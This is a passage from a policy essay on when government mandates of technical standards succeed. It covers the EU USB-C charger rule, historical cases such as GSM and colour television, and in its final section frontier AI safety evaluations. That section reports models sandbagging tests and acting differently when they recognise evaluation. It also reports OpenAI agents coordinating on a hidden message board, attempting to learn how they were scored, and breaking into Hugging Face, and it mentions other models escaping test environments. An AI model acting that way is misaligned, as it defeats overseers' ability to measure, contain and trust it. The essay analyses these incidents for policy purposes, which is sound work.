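The history of the voluntary agreement partly supports the objection. The 2009 memorandum was meant not to hinder innovation, and it let signatories sell non-compliant phones if its terms failed to keep up with new technology. Makers could therefore replace micro-USB with USB-C without waiting for permission. If the EU had written micro-USB into law in 2009, makers could not have dropped it until the law was changed.

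The directive lets the Commission update the connector, the charging method or the list of devices through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or four if they extend the period. This power lasts five years from 27 December 2022. The Commission first used it in June 2023, before any of the duties applied, to amend the technical specifications, according to *Ghidul pentru interpretarea Directivei common charger*, the Romanian regulator ANCOM's copy of the Commission's guidance. The Council, by contrast, took six years to revise the MAC television directive.

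This procedure suits improvements to USB-C itself. In 2022 the USB Implementers Forum raised the limit of USB Power Delivery from 100 to 240 watts without changing the shape of the plug. Manufacturers can also add their own faster charging methods, as long as USB Power Delivery still works fully. Four Chinese manufacturers released a rival method in 2021 that delivers up to 200 watts, and Huawei sells a charger that supports both that method and USB Power Delivery.

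The rules make it harder to introduce a new connector. Before adopting a specification, the Commission must consider how far the market has accepted it, but a company cannot build that acceptance by selling phones in the EU with only the new socket. It could try the connector in other countries or on devices the directive doesn't cover, or first persuade the rest of the industry to make it an international standard. A company therefore has much less to gain from designing a connector on its own, as Apple did with Lightning.

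A manufacturer could also avoid the USB-C requirement by making a phone that charges only wirelessly, because the directive applies only to devices that can charge by cable. The Commission may later set rules for wireless charging too, and the directive required it to request harmonised standards by the end of 2024.

There is no evidence yet that the rule has blocked a better connector. This is weak reassurance, because the rule has applied for less than two years and a design that a company never develops leaves no trace. Any loss also depends on how much better than USB-C a connector could be. USB-C already supplies far more power than a phone needs, so Europe probably gave up less by mandating it than it would have by mandating micro-USB in 2009.

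### What has happened since 2024

Some sellers have gone further than the law requires. Apple sells iPads in the EU without a charger (Adorno, 2026, *The Reason Why European iPads Don't Come With A Charger*). Since the rules began to cover laptops, many shops have sold laptops only without a charger (News.at, 2026, *Laptop ohne Ladegerät*). Whether this has reduced waste depends on how many customers then buy a charger separately. The Commission must report on this by 28 December 2026 and may propose a ban on selling devices and chargers together.

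The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), published in June, six months after the directive's deadline, considers devices that the law does not yet cover. The table combines the study's 2023 sample with its estimates of what extending the law to these devices would change in an average year from 2026 to 2035.

| Device | Models with a USB-C socket, 2023 | Electronic waste (tonnes) | Savings for consumers (€ million) | Cost to makers (€ million) |
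|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual and augmented reality headsets | 8 of 20 | −85 | 23 | 10 |
| Drones for personal use | 11 of 17 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Videogame controllers | 18 of 23 | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Smartwatches and other wearables | 4 of 63 | +116 | 52 | 23 |

Consumers would save about €78 million a year, and makers would pay about €33 million. But total waste would rise by 32 tonnes a year. Wearables already come without a charger, so there is little waste left to avoid, and adapting their charging pads would use more material. The Commission nevertheless favours including all four groups, mainly for consumer convenience.

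It recommends leaving out electric toothbrushes. The pins in a USB-C socket are close together, so moisture can cause a short circuit, and the sockets repeatedly failed manufacturers' tests. The case is a warning against extending a good standard to every similar product.

A matching socket also does not guarantee that a device will charge. More than 60% of owners in the study had trouble at least once with a charger other than the one supplied. The Commission attributes some of these problems to products that have the right socket but do not follow the full USB specification.

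The directive governs devices, while other legislation governs chargers. From 14 December 2028, chargers for radio equipment must have at least one USB-C port and a detachable cable. The Commission expects this to make 35–40% of the EU charger market interoperable, on top of about 50% through the directive, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances in the completion of the Common Charger initiative*. It also estimates that consumers could save around €100 million a year by 2035, as heise online's *From 2028* reports.

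### How much had the market already done?

In 2021 about 20% of smartphones had a proprietary connector, and about 39% of mobile phones, mostly cheap ones, still used micro-USB. That leaves roughly 40% with USB-C. The impact assessment adopted an industry forecast that micro-USB would be nearly gone by 2024 without a new law, but projected that proprietary connectors would keep 22% of the market.

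On these figures, USB-C's share of phones would have risen from about two in five to nearly four in five without the law. The law mainly affected the remaining fifth, nearly all of which were iPhones. Apple switched to USB-C with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

Even that fifth may overstate the law's effect. Apple had already moved some tablets and laptops to USB-C, so it might eventually have moved the iPhone too. But it kept Lightning on the iPhone for eleven years, through two memorandums and repeated complaints, and switched only after the EU set a date. The law probably brought the switch forward by several years.

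The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards sought views in *Common charger for electrical devices* (2024) and received 104 substantive responses. In October 2026 the government announced that it would not introduce a similar law in Great Britain for now, partly because 35% of respondents thought USB-C was already the industry default. The spread of USB-C in Britain is poor evidence that the market would have settled on it without the European rule, because Apple sells the same USB-C iPhone in London as in Paris, and British buyers therefore get most of the convenience of that rule.

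## What made intervention work in these cases

The eight cases contain eleven government decisions to back a standard, because three of the cases had two decisions each. The FCC backed two colour television systems and two AM stereo systems in turn, and Europe and the United States each wrote a rule for car charging plugs. Six of the eleven decisions worked, in the sense that most of the firms concerned went on to follow the chosen standard.

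Six conditions look as if they might explain the difference:

1. The parties lose more from having no standard than from losing the choice of standard.
2. Someone has built and tested a candidate.
3. Owners of equipment already in use can bear the cost of switching.
4. The government has a lever that reaches everyone who matters.
5. The engineers who must apply the standard accept it.
6. Inspectors can check compliance, and the government can revise the standard.

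The ratings below describe each case at the time the government made its decision. The table leaves out AM stereo because the FCC declined in 1982 to choose a system.

| Decision | 1. Any standard beats none | 2. Tested candidate | 3. Bearable switching | 4. Lever reaches all | 5. Engineers accept | 6. Can check and revise | Worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway couplers, 1893 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
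| Boiler rules, 1907–21 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour TV (CBS), 1950 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Colour TV (NTSC), 1953 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AM stereo (Magnavox), 1980 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| AM stereo (Motorola), 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| GSM, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
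| MAC, 1986 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Car plugs, Europe, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car plugs, US, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Phone chargers, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The conditions with strong support

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the government had a lever that reached every firm. It did in five of the six successes and in none of the five failures. In the failures, the government regulated the firms that were easiest to reach, but its rules did not bind the firms that mattered. The FCC licensed stations but not set makers. The MAC directive bound BSB but not Sky. The American charger rule bound operators who took federal money, but Tesla had built its network without depending on that money.

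Colour television in 1953 is the exception. The FCC had the same power as in 1950, when its intervention failed. But this time the engineers had written the standard themselves and old sets could receive it, so the FCC no longer had to force anyone to adopt it. Limited power is enough when nobody important wants to hold out. Phone chargers are the reverse case, since Apple did want to hold out but the EU could compel it by controlling access to the EU market.

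Engineers accepted the standard in all six successes and in only one of the failures. They can preserve a decision that their employers would like to abandon, as French and German specialists did when they privately preferred narrowband GSM. They can also undo one quickly, as when broadcast engineers attacked the FCC's vote for Magnavox and it lasted less than four months. But acceptance is hard to interpret as evidence, because firms tend to accept the standard they expect to win, as American carmakers did when they switched from CCS. Acceptance alone also did little for railway couplers, whose design the industry's engineers had agreed on six years before Congress acted.

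All six successes also had a tested candidate standard and manageable switching costs. So did two of the failures, the 1993 AM stereo mandate and the American charger rule, so these conditions seem necessary but not sufficient. Governments could limit switching costs somewhat. They gave railroads seven years to comply, let old boilers run at lower pressure, and applied the charging rules only to new equipment. The FCC had no such option in 1950, because every existing set lost a station's picture as soon as the station changed to CBS colour.

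A government with very strong leverage can still impose large switching costs. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) reports that Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in the late 1960s, although voters had overwhelmingly rejected the change in a referendum. Drivers could not opt out because they had no other road network to use.

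### The conditions with weak support

Only two of the six successes, GSM and the European car plug, clearly met the condition that everyone would rather accept a standard they didn't prefer than have none. This is surprising, since that condition comes closest to the definition of a standards deadlock. Besen and Saloner's classification helps explain this. It is based on how much the parties want any common standard and how much each cares which one wins.

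Besen and Saloner describe four types of situation. If the parties badly want a common standard and don't mind which, they have a coordination problem and usually solve it themselves. If they badly want one but disagree about which, as with GSM, they have a conflict and will be under strong pressure to settle it. If they care about their own candidates and have little interest in a common standard, Besen and Saloner expect stalemate unless a dominant firm imposes one. The set makers of 1950 were in roughly this position. In the last type, as with standards for weights and measures, everyone would benefit a little but nobody would benefit enough to do the work.

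Firms in the same industry can also be in different positions. AM stations and radio makers had a coordination problem, while the inventors had conflicting interests. Nearly all phone makers had a coordination problem, but Apple preferred to remain incompatible. In this it resembled what Besen and Saloner call reluctant leaders, companies that keep others from using a standard because compatibility would help their rivals.

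Governments can sometimes change these preferences, as conflicting state rules did for many railroads and boiler makers. So a government may not need to wait for the condition to hold before acting, because early, local rules can sometimes bring it about.

There is weak evidence that intervention generally works when compliance can be checked and the standard revised, because three of the five failures also met that condition. In 1951, for example, anyone could tell which colour signal a station was broadcasting. The ability to revise did limit the damage, though. The FCC replaced the CBS system in about half the time the Council took to revise the MAC directive.

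### The case that fits badly

Few AM stations adopted the stereo standard mandated in 1993, even though its ratings are almost identical to those for the 1953 colour television standard, which became the national system.

The only difference in the table is in the first column, and the six conditions leave out its cause. Viewers wanted colour television once it became affordable, while AM was losing its music listeners. A standard can remove an obstacle to buying a product, but it can't make people want the product. A seventh condition, that enough people want what the standard makes possible, would have predicted both this result and the failure of HD-MAC.

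This also makes the FCC's refusal to choose in 1982 a poor example of what happens when a government leaves an industry without a standard that people want.

### Acting early and knowing little

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1987 that a government has most influence over a standard when it knows least about which one to choose. Early on, few people have bought anything, so a modest subsidy, purchase or rule can send the whole market one way, but nobody yet knows how the candidates will turn out. By the time the evidence is in, many more people have bought equipment, and the government can change little without leaving many of them with equipment that is useless. David had described this problem in the title of an earlier working paper as "narrow windows, blind giants, and angry orphans".

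Some critics took this line of thought as an argument for governments to pick winners. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that it was an argument against doing so. A government can instead try to delay the market's commitment until more is known, and it can pay for better information, which is worth more the harder a choice is to reverse. Waiting leaves today's buyers without a common standard, so the right time to stop waiting depends on how fast useful evidence is arriving. He wanted economists to ask when a government should act, as well as in which markets.

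Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, model a market where buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two standards. Each buyer likes one of them better, but also values a standard more if many others already use it. The better standard is the one most buyers prefer, but the government doesn't know which that is.

Suppose buyers value their favourite standard at 1 more than its rival, and each existing user adds 0.05 to a standard's value. Once a standard leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer its rival will choose it (21 × 0.05 is more than 1), and the market has locked in. A government that cares only about current users should support the leader, because the next buyer then benefits the larger group. One that cares only about the distant future should wait until the lead is 20 and then steer the next 10 buyers to the lagging standard. Halving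 the lead gives more time to learn before the market locks in, while still allowing for the leader probably being ahead for a reason. For governments in between, Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that the best policy may be not to intervene.

The model supports David's advice to delay, but it fits the eight cases only loosely. In the model, nobody owns the standards, so there are no patents, lawsuits or firms that refuse to concede. The model's government can also direct buyers as it likes, which the FCC could not do.

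Colour television is the best evidence for David's argument. In 1946, when few people owned sets, the FCC could easily have imposed an incompatible colour system, but it had no suitable one to choose. By 1950 millions of sets were in use, and the FCC still misjudged the prospects of RCA's system. By 1953 it knew enough to choose well, and it could still act only because the good system worked with the sets people already owned.

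Even 1953 was early, judged by picture quality. PAL and SECAM, the colour systems used in most of the world outside North America and Japan, came about 15 years after the American standard and gave significantly better pictures, according to the economists Farrell and Shapiro (1992). But better pictures might not have justified another 15 years of black and white.

AM stereo supports only half of the argument. The FCC lacked good information in 1980, but it was under no pressure from an installed base to hurry. It was also partly responsible for its lack of information. It declined to run its own tests and, according to Braun, never told the industry's test committee which tests to run or how to make the measurements. The committee also had no authority to recommend a winner. For high-definition television, broadcasters and trade associations pledged $13–15 million for a laboratory to compare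 the rival systems, and an advisory committee was to recommend one to the FCC. This is close to David's idea of improving the information before choosing.

The American charger rule fits David's argument worst. The highway agency acted more than twelve years after the first Nissan Leaf reached American buyers, so by his argument it should have been well informed and nearly powerless. Its influence was indeed small, though mainly because its means of influence was so narrow. But it didn't know the one fact that mattered, that the carmakers were about to switch to Tesla's connector, and no laboratory test would have revealed this. The rule did follow David's advice in one respect, since it required "at least" a CCS connector and so left room for Tesla's.

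GSM suggests the trade-off between influence and information isn't always as severe as David feared. European governments reserved a nearly empty radio band and commissioned prototypes before deciding, so in 1987 they had both influence and test results. They could do this because they controlled the band.

### What Besen and Johnson recommended

The most direct earlier attempt at such a list is *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry* (Besen and Johnson, 1986), a study for the research institute RAND that covered broadcasting and cellular radio. It reached three conclusions about when formal standard-setting, by either a government or a private body, is worthwhile.

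Formal standard-setting may matter most when users don't know each other's preferences and no technology is clearly better. AM stereo fit this description closely, so by this reasoning the FCC refused to choose when a choice would have been most useful. The close scores that it cited as a reason for refusing also meant that a wrong choice would have done little harm.

Governments should avoid mandates while the technology is changing rapidly. The CBS decision and HD-MAC both illustrate the risk. GSM is a partial counterexample, because its engineers chose a digital system while digital radio was developing fast and CDMA was only a few years away. They fixed the general approach and kept revising the details, so a mandate's level of detail may matter as much as its timing.

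The case for a mandate is weakest when people use a technology in widely varying ways. For example, a Combo 2 charging connector suits a car but not a moped, and a USB-C socket suits a phone but not an electric toothbrush. None of the six conditions covers this variation, since all of them could hold for one kind of device and fail for another.

The advice on unclear preferences and the advice on rapid change can conflict, because no technology is clearly better when all of them are new. When they do, a government has to judge whether the candidates are close in quality because they have matured, like the AM stereo systems, or because they are unfinished, like the colour systems of 1950.

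### What the safety rules needed in addition

The coupler and boiler cases met most of the same conditions as the successful compatibility standards, but they also needed three things that GSM and the European car plug mostly did not.

One factor was a public count of the harm. Firms notice when products don't fit together, because they lose sales or have to pay for adapters. But a brakeman's death hardly appeared in a railroad's accounts, and such deaths became a national issue only after a federal agency had counted them. Counting alone was not enough for boilers, since the Hartford company was already counting the harm they caused more than 25 years before Massachusetts passed its law. Still, it's hard to see how anyone could have argued for either rule, or later judged whether it had helped, without such figures.

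Inspection was another reason intervention worked. People notice an incompatible plug the first time they try to use it, and a worker could check a coupler by eye. Weak boiler seams were harder to spot, so boilers needed trained inspectors whose employers lost money if the inspectors passed a bad boiler.

Safety rules also needed penalties that cost more than compliance. By the railroads' own estimate of what couplers cost, a single fine was enough to make compliance cheaper if the chance of being fined was above about 25–30%. By Coffin's higher estimate, that chance had to be near 100%, so the Act also relied on repeated fines, lawsuits and the ban on interstate use. For boilers, the main penalty was probably that the owner could not legally run the boiler.

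A firm that ignores a compatibility standard usually hurts its own business. An operator that built something other than GSM in 1992 would have had few phones to offer and no roaming agreements. But some firms profit from being incompatible, which is why the phone charger rule needed national authorities to enforce it even though nobody's safety was at stake. Enforcement is needed when a firm gains by ignoring a standard that everyone else has adopted. That is true of most firms under a safety rule but only a few under a common plug standard.

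### Does it take a disaster?

People often say that governments act only after a catastrophe. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes a more careful version of this claim about AI. It argues that rapid progress on binding international rules "may only" become possible when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could bring this about. Its evidence includes the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl and the bank rules that followed the crash of 2007–08. It accepts that limited coordination in narrow areas is possible without a crisis.

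Governments do not always need a disaster to break a deadlock over standards. Fifteen national delegations narrowed down GSM's design without one, and a binding directive reserved its frequencies. Governments acted on a warning that incompatible systems would soon fill the band. The EU also chose a car plug without a disaster. In both cases, though, each country expected to gain from a common standard and had little reason to cheat later, so this is weak evidence about agreements that require countries to give something up.

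The two safety cases are better tests of the Chatham House account, and they give different results. Brakemen died one at a time, and Congress passed the coupler law after years of statistics, campaigning and state laws, not in response to a single accident. Boilers fit the account much better. Scattered explosions that killed hundreds of people a year changed very little, while the Brockton explosion led to a state law within two years. But the national code did not need another disaster, because manufacturers wanted a single set of rules.

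Chatham House also asks why some crises produce rules and others don't. It finds that the 2007–08 crash produced rules because it hurt all the major economies in similar ways, had a cause that experts understood, and struck a sector that already had institutions and officials with the authority to act. COVID-19 was far deadlier, but countries disputed its origins and blamed each other, and it led to few lasting international rules or institutions. The Brockton explosion resembles the crash because the inquest traced it to the lap seam, and Massachusetts already had inspectors and a legislature that could bind every factory owner in the state.

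The three crises that Chatham House studied in detail can show what distinguishes a useful crisis from a wasted one. They can't show that a crisis is necessary, because the sample includes no cases without one. The coupler law is some evidence that a crisis isn't necessary, at least within one country. None of the eight cases is an international safety agreement between rivals, so they don't test the claim in the setting that matters most to Chatham House.

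### What eight cases cannot show

The eight cases have a similar bias, because in each one a government either acted or deliberately declined to. Some industries settled their standards without government help. Early American carmakers were numerous and small, and their parts didn't fit together. All of them stood to gain from common standards, and many paid to help write them, as Besen and Saloner report. In home video recording, VHS and Betamax competed for buyers without any regulator intervening, and VHS won. Television stereo falls in between, because American manufacturers agreed on a system and then asked the FCC only to protect it, without ruling out others.

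Besen and Saloner think private agreement depends on how large the benefits are, how far the parties' interests diverge, whether a few participants can block a decision, and whether the winners can compensate the losers. At least the first two factors favored agreement among the carmakers, while most of the four worked against agreement on AM stereo.

There are also too few cases. Six conditions that are either met or not can combine in 64 ways, and eleven decisions cover only a few of these. All six successes had a tested candidate, bearable switching costs, willing engineers and a rule that could be checked and revised, so we can't tell which of these a government could have done without. Four of the eleven decisions came from one agency, the FCC, so they aren't independent. Anyone rating the decisions now also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to conclude that engineers never really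 accepted a standard that failed.

We also cannot observe what would have happened if the government had decided otherwise. David points out that this is hardest to imagine for technologies used across much of the economy, because everything built around them would have developed differently too. Comparisons between countries help a little. Cabral and Kretschmer find that Europe's early lead over America in mobile phones later disappeared. They conclude that either one side chose badly or the two valued early and later users differently. Although this is one of the best comparisons available, it can't show which explanation is right.

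## Do the conditions hold for safety evaluations of frontier AI models?

Safety evaluations of AI models serve roughly the same purpose as boiler inspections, which is to find danger before anyone gets hurt. The inspectors who passed the Brockton boiler could not see the crack in its seam, and evaluators often can't see what makes a model dangerous either. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. By December 2026 the European Union required evaluations by law, while the United States and Britain still relied on developers agreeing to them.

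### What evaluations measure

Evaluators mostly look for skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a model works against the people running it.

Tests of cyberattack skill can come close to real attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets AI models try to break in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest network unaided in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The test therefore measures what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary user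 could get from them.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless stand-ins. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The core tasks were finished by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. Only about nine people finished in total, too few to rule out that AI doubles the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

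Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested how readily models hide what they are doing, which is one ingredient of loss of control. In one test, a model takes a chemistry exam after reading that its developer will not release models that score above 50%. It fails the safety test if it deliberately gives wrong answers. Across all the tests, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of runs before training meant to prevent this, and in 0.4% afterward.

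### What the developers disagree about

Most large developers publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, the levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic set nearly the same thresholds for biology, since both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. xAI's 2025 risk management framework instead required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous questions, which tests the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

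OpenAI's 2025 policy had two formal levels for cyberattack, while Anthropic's policy at the time had none. The policies differed most on loss of control. OpenAI treated a model's ability to copy itself, or to underperform on purpose, as a research topic without a threshold. xAI used a public benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure, and a model passed if it lied less than half the time.

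These differences make results hard to compare, but they probably aren't what prevents a common standard. A television set in 1950 could work with only one colour system, whereas a developer can run both its own tests and a rival's on the same model. If the rival's test became the standard, the developer would pay little more than the cost of running it.

Developers and governments argue more about who may require a test, see the results and hold up a release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May 2026 draft of the American order on testing gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

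This is closer to the second payoff table, in which both firms skip a costly safety test, than to a standards deadlock. Some developers seem to see it that way. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should settle such choices and that many parts of a federal framework already exist. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that several developers have also called for slower frontier development. A firm that asks everyone to slow down while keeping up its own pace is behaving as the table predicts.

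### Voluntary testing in the United States

Seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

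Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have scored low because it broke its promise or because it disclosed nothing, and an outsider cannot tell which.

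The government's own testing began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described these as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Such agreements last only while both sides want them. At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but according to a parliamentary committee cited in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the British institute could not get access to some models.

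President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It does not mention biology or loss of control. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify as "covered frontier models", and developers may then choose to give the government early access. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

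On 4 August the White House went over the resulting framework with the leading developers. It had no plans to publish the document (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch and limit their own employees' access to them during the review. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

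Critics objected to it for opposite reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Both could be right, because a secret voluntary scheme puts little pressure on a firm that stays out but can still hurt small firms if customers start to prefer models that the government has reviewed.

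On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

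The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions unanswered. The external auditor is the most promising part, though independence alone would not give an auditor the stake in the result that boiler insurers had.

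### Europe's legal duty and its fallback

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Act identifies these models mainly by their training compute. Evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art and include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but the Act does not specify particular tests. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

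Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in some of the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code covers cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and generally calls for developers to use outside evaluators. Most leading Western developers signed it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must still show the Commission that they meet their legal duties by other adequate means.

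A harmonised standard would give developers more certainty, because those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. But European standards bodies have been slow. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which the Commission had requested in 2023.

If the standards bodies decline a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely soon, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Developers that follow them get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow a harmonised standard. Developers may use an alternative if they can justify it as equally good. The Commission must repeal the common specifications when it accepts a harmonised standard on the same subject.

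This resembles the deadline in Farrell and Simcoe's model. The Commission had no such threat when it asked for a common car plug in 2010, and it has been reluctant to use the one it has now. When the standards for high-risk AI systems were late, it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties until standards or other guidance were ready, so standards bodies may now expect another extension.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has asked for a standard, and its 2023 request did not cover frontier models. The Act separately allows it to write common rules if it finds the code of practice inadequate, but in August 2025 it found the code adequate.

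### Britain and the Paris Call

Britain has a respected testing body, AISI, but no law to back it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a release. Its suggestions include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and it wants to explore a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

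Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, which the committee says puts them beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain still has leverage through access to its market, though less than the EU has.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France and five other countries signed on 9 November 2026, relies on persuasion. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A declaration like this could work as a focal point if developers only needed to know which test the others would use, but it gives them no reason to accept a burden that their rivals avoid.

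### How far to trust the results

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000. An evaluation of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999 to the power of 500), and cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tasks. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will go wrong about 1,000 times a day. Running more tests is expensive, but it solves the problem of missing rare failures.

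More tests do not help if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and humans in the study reached 92%.

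Schoen and colleagues found that recognising a test changes what their models do. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Making them more aware of this reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased covert actions. Some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Evaluations therefore give better evidence of danger than of safety. A model that takes over a network in a test is able to do so, since this doesn't happen by accident. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have had poor tools or held back. Loss-of-control tests are even harder to interpret, because an untrustworthy model has a reason to pass them.

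In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of control during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that two OpenAI researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

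METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores, which makes those scores harder to interpret. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, but it also exposed a loss-of-control problem.

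Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into outside systems from test environments, and a Meta model broke into another company's service after a contractor mistakenly gave it internet access. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own cybersecurity tests, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Any evaluation standard for agents now needs rules about containment as well as about what to measure.

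### The six conditions

The table rates the six conditions for each kind of evaluation. The fourth row describes the EU, which has the strongest lever. Neither US federal law nor British national law requires these tests, so for those countries the fourth row would be "no" in all three columns.

| Condition | Cyberattack | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any standard beats none | Partly | No | Partly |
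| 2. Tested candidate | Yes | Partly | No |
| 3. Bearable switching | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 4. Lever reaches all | Partly | Partly | No |
| 5. Engineers accept | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Can check and revise | Partly | Partly | No |

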